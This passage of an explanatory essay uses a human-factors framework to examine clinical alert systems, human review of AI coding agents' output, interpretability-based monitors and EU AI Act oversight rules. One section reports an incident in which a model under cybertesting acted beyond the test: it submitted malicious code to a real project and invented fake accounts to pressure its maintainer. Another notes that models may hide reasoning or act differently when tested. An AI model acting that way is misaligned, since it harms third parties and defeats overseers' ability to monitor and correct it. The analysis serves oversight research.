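CONCERN also has a different role from the predictions in the nurse experiment, which offered an alternative to a judgement the nurse could already make. CONCERN shows the nurses' own concern to the whole team, so a doctor may learn something from the icon that they would otherwise have missed. This may be why it worked, but the trial did not compare it with a system that lacked this feature.

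The same feature makes CONCERN depend on local habits. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says that charting practices vary between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. Staff may take longer to enter the vital signs they have measured when a shift gets busier. The demands of the work can therefore affect what the artifact shows, and the icon might be least up to date when the ward is busiest.

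The trial can show that hospital units with CONCERN did better on average than units without it under real working conditions, but not what staff did when the icon was green and the patient was deteriorating. A good average could also hide some patients who were worse off. The nurse experiment can show how far a wrong prediction moves someone's judgement, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and how people rated the same patients without them. It can't show how often this would happen on a ward, or whether a colleague would catch the mistake. The same tool could improve average outcomes and still mislead staff when its predictions are wrong.

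CONCERN's success is also weak evidence about predictive alerts in general. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital surveillance systems. For systems based on predictive models, the pooled odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the credible interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. That calculation did not include CONCERN, and Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in the estimates. They suggest that even an accurate model may not help patients if it doesn't change decisions, if nobody knows who should act on it, or if staff have already noticed the problem.

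### Work since the nurse experiment

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the nurse experiment or a new Joint Activity Testing result in 2026. Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and it takes expertise to run. The Ohio State team is developing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier for others to use.

The closest recent result comes from a different kind of task. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Among the students who saw misleading explanations, confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, so asking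 them how sure they were would not have caught the errors. These were novices too, so the trial doesn't show how experienced clinicians would respond.

The Ohio State lab has also turned to design. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew on earlier research to write fourteen guidelines for machines that work with people. They are meant to help a team detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift perspective and coordinate. The first requirement on an earlier version of the lab's list was that a machine should show people where it doesn't fit the real situation, even when it can't detect this itself. The annotations in the nurse experiment could have done this when they highlighted data that contradicted the prediction, but participants mostly followed the prediction anyway. Rayo has said that even a technology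 that does well on the guidelines probably isn't ready for use until someone has tested it with people.

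## How does the triad apply to people overseeing AI agents?

The nurses in the Ohio State experiment received a prediction and then decided for themselves. Many AI systems now do the work themselves. They write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, and a person checks the result. Oversight is this checking, plus the ability and authority to correct or stop the system. To analyse oversight with the triad, one first has to decide where the AI belongs in it.

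### Agent or artifact?

A coding system of this kind is an agent by the founders' definitions, because it pursues a goal and changes its plan when something goes wrong. Researchers disagree about what this implies. Xu and colleagues treat the AI as a cognitive agent that works under human leadership. Naikar and colleagues think models of one person with one machine are too narrow, since real work involves many people and many machines. Others avoid the word "teammate" and speak of "joint activity", as the Ohio State lab does in the name of its testing method. People expect a teammate to warn them before it fails, but a program may be unable to. "Joint activity" implies only that each party's actions depend on the other's and need coordinating.

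These views are mostly compatible. Xu and colleagues address who should be in charge, and Naikar and colleagues address how much of an organisation to include. But a human can lead only if they can follow what the agent is doing. Otherwise they are in the double bind Woods described in 1985, responsible for the outcome but with little real authority over it.

A coding agent also has two roles in the triad. It acts as an agent when it edits a program, and it produces an artifact when it writes a summary that represents those edits to the person checking them. A pressure gauge doesn't cause the pressure it shows, but a coding agent does the work it describes and writes much of what its overseer reads.

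### A fault in a ticket shop

Software teams usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges them into the main program. The triad was not designed for this work, so the analysis of the invented case below is an interpretation.

An online ticket shop has been charging some customers twice, and a developer asks a model to fix the problem. The model adds a rule that rejects any order identical to one placed in the previous minute. It writes tests, which pass, and states in its summary that duplicate charges can no longer occur. But the rule will also reject the second order when someone buys a ticket and, a few seconds later, buys another for a friend.

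The demands on the reviewer are the number of changes waiting, how unfamiliar each one is, and how much harm a missed fault would do. The agents are the model, the developer who instructed it, and the reviewer. The representations are the code changes, the test results and the summary. These three agree only because one model produced them all using the same definition of a duplicate, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the code is correct than it appears to be.

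Suppose only the demands change. On a quiet day, the reviewer might wonder why a customer would order twice. With twice as many changes waiting for review, they may check only that the code matches the summary, which it does. If the rule applied to newsletter sign-ups instead of payments, the same lapse would do almost no harm.

Suppose the shop now gets a more reliable model. The old one made a serious mistake in 5% of its changes, and the reviewer caught 80% of them, so 1% of changes went through with a serious mistake. The new model makes a serious mistake in only 1% of its changes, but a reviewer who rarely sees one has become less watchful and catches 30%, so 0.7% of changes go through with a serious mistake. The model makes 80% fewer serious mistakes per change, but the model and reviewer together let through only 30% fewer. If the team also doubles its output, the number of missed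 mistakes rises from 1 to 1.4 for every 100 changes it used to make. These numbers are invented, and a reviewer who stayed watchful would do much better. Replacing the reviewer could matter as much as replacing the model, since someone who had worked in ticket sales might see the problem at once.

Finally, the original model and the busy reviewer could stay the same, with the summary replaced by a list of last month's orders that the new rule would have rejected. The reviewer would then see pairs of genuine purchases. Unlike the code changes, which showed the lines of text that differed, the list shows how the rule would affect customers. It also comes from sales records, which the model did not write. The list would help with this fault but not with a security hole.

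Reviewers already rely on AI for some of their representations. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention. Many also check the AI's work. One developer described using an AI comment only to find the relevant place in the code, then reading the code and drawing their own conclusion. This is a sensible way to use comments that may be wrong, but it doesn't help reviewers find faults the AI doesn't flag.

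### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

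The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The table converts them into numbers of pull requests, treating all the earlier figures as if they came from the same period.

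| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague had looked at rose about ninefold.

Scrutiny had declined for all code, but the reviewers seem to have examined AI-written code at least as closely as the rest. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

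*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger collection of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines roughly halved after early 2024, even on changes with no detectable AI involvement. In that collection, though, changes with detectable AI use were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment.

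### Does this support the law of stretched systems?

The company used better coding tools to produce more code rather than to give its developers more time for careful review, as Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems would predict. Human review became the bottleneck.

This is a poor test of the law because the company had ordered its staff to produce more, though He and colleagues found some evidence that the order was not the main cause. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but it rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Developers also worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These results fit the law, but they would also fit an ambitious target that developers could meet only once they had the tools.

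The study supports the worry that reviewers are overloaded, but gives less support to the worry that the overload is letting more faults through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many earlier human reviews may have found little.

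But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse it. A customer who can't buy a second ticket may give up, and the shop may never find out. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A slow decline could produce much the same results for a year or two.

### Reading a model's internal activity

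An overseer can also try to follow how the agent reached its result. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a person or another program can read it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that researchers at the AI company Anthropic expect this written reasoning to become less informative, because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps.

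Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but researchers are having more success translating some of its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

In the triad, such a translation is a new representation, with an advantage over the agent's own summary because the agent did not write it for the reviewer. It is also a clear example of an artifact that interprets the world for its user, so the important question is whether the user can tell when it is wrong. An anaesthetist who doubts an oximeter can look at the patient, but someone who doubts a translation of a model's internal activity has little to compare it with except what the model writes and does. A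 mistaken translation might also read as smoothly as a correct one.

For now, these tools are probably most useful for choosing which of an agent's actions to examine more closely. Serious misconduct may still be so rare that most alarms are false, as they were in the hypothetical plant.

### Norbert's Contrast and the AISI incident

In their 2006 book, Woods and Hollnagel proposed that artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. They called this generalisation Norbert's Contrast, after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It fairly described the expert systems of the 1980s, which had only the information their users typed in. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how well it fits a recent agent.

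In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

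"Literal-minded" describes this behaviour poorly, because the model was using a great deal of context. Nobody had told it to invent people, and doing so required some understanding of how software projects work and what might make a maintainer give in.

"Disconnected from the world" fits better, though in a different sense than in the 1980s. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to AISI, telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

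Old expert systems went wrong because they lacked facts about the situation, which a user could in principle supply. Mythos 5 could state the relevant fact and still act against it, so supplying more context may not be enough. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, which suggests the problem isn't unique to Mythos 5. But AISI had made the original test unusually permissive, and the model stayed within bounds in 34 of the 43 runs, so the incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

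People can use context, but they don't always do so, as the nurse experiment showed. They do have a stake in the outcome, since a nurse or a software maintainer has to live with the consequences of a bad decision. This may now be the most durable difference between people and AI.

The incident also suggests that overseers should look at an agent's effects on the world. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team discovered the problem after detecting unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Like the list of rejected ticket orders, these transfers were effects of the agent's actions, and the model's written reasoning would have been a less dependable guide. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.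 A model that suspects it is being tested may also act differently from how it would in real use, a difficulty the original framework did not address.

### Rules that call for human oversight

Morey, Rayo and Woods have criticised Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They argue that both call for human oversight without examining how AI shapes the overseer's judgement.

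Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

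The law therefore recognises that AI can affect the overseer's judgement, so the criticism is too strong on that point. NIST's framework also has an appendix on human–AI interaction, which lists how people interpret AI output among the subjects that need more research. But knowing about automation bias doesn't guarantee that an overseer can resist it. The ticket shop's reviewer could know about it and still not think of the customer buying a second ticket. Article 14 does not specifically require anyone to test whether overseers notice when the system is wrong, though a regulator could decide that "effectively" implies such a test.

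Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, left its wording unchanged but postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

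The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration and border work. A second person helps most if they have different information from the first. If both look at the same two photographs beside the same confidence score, they may well make the same mistake.
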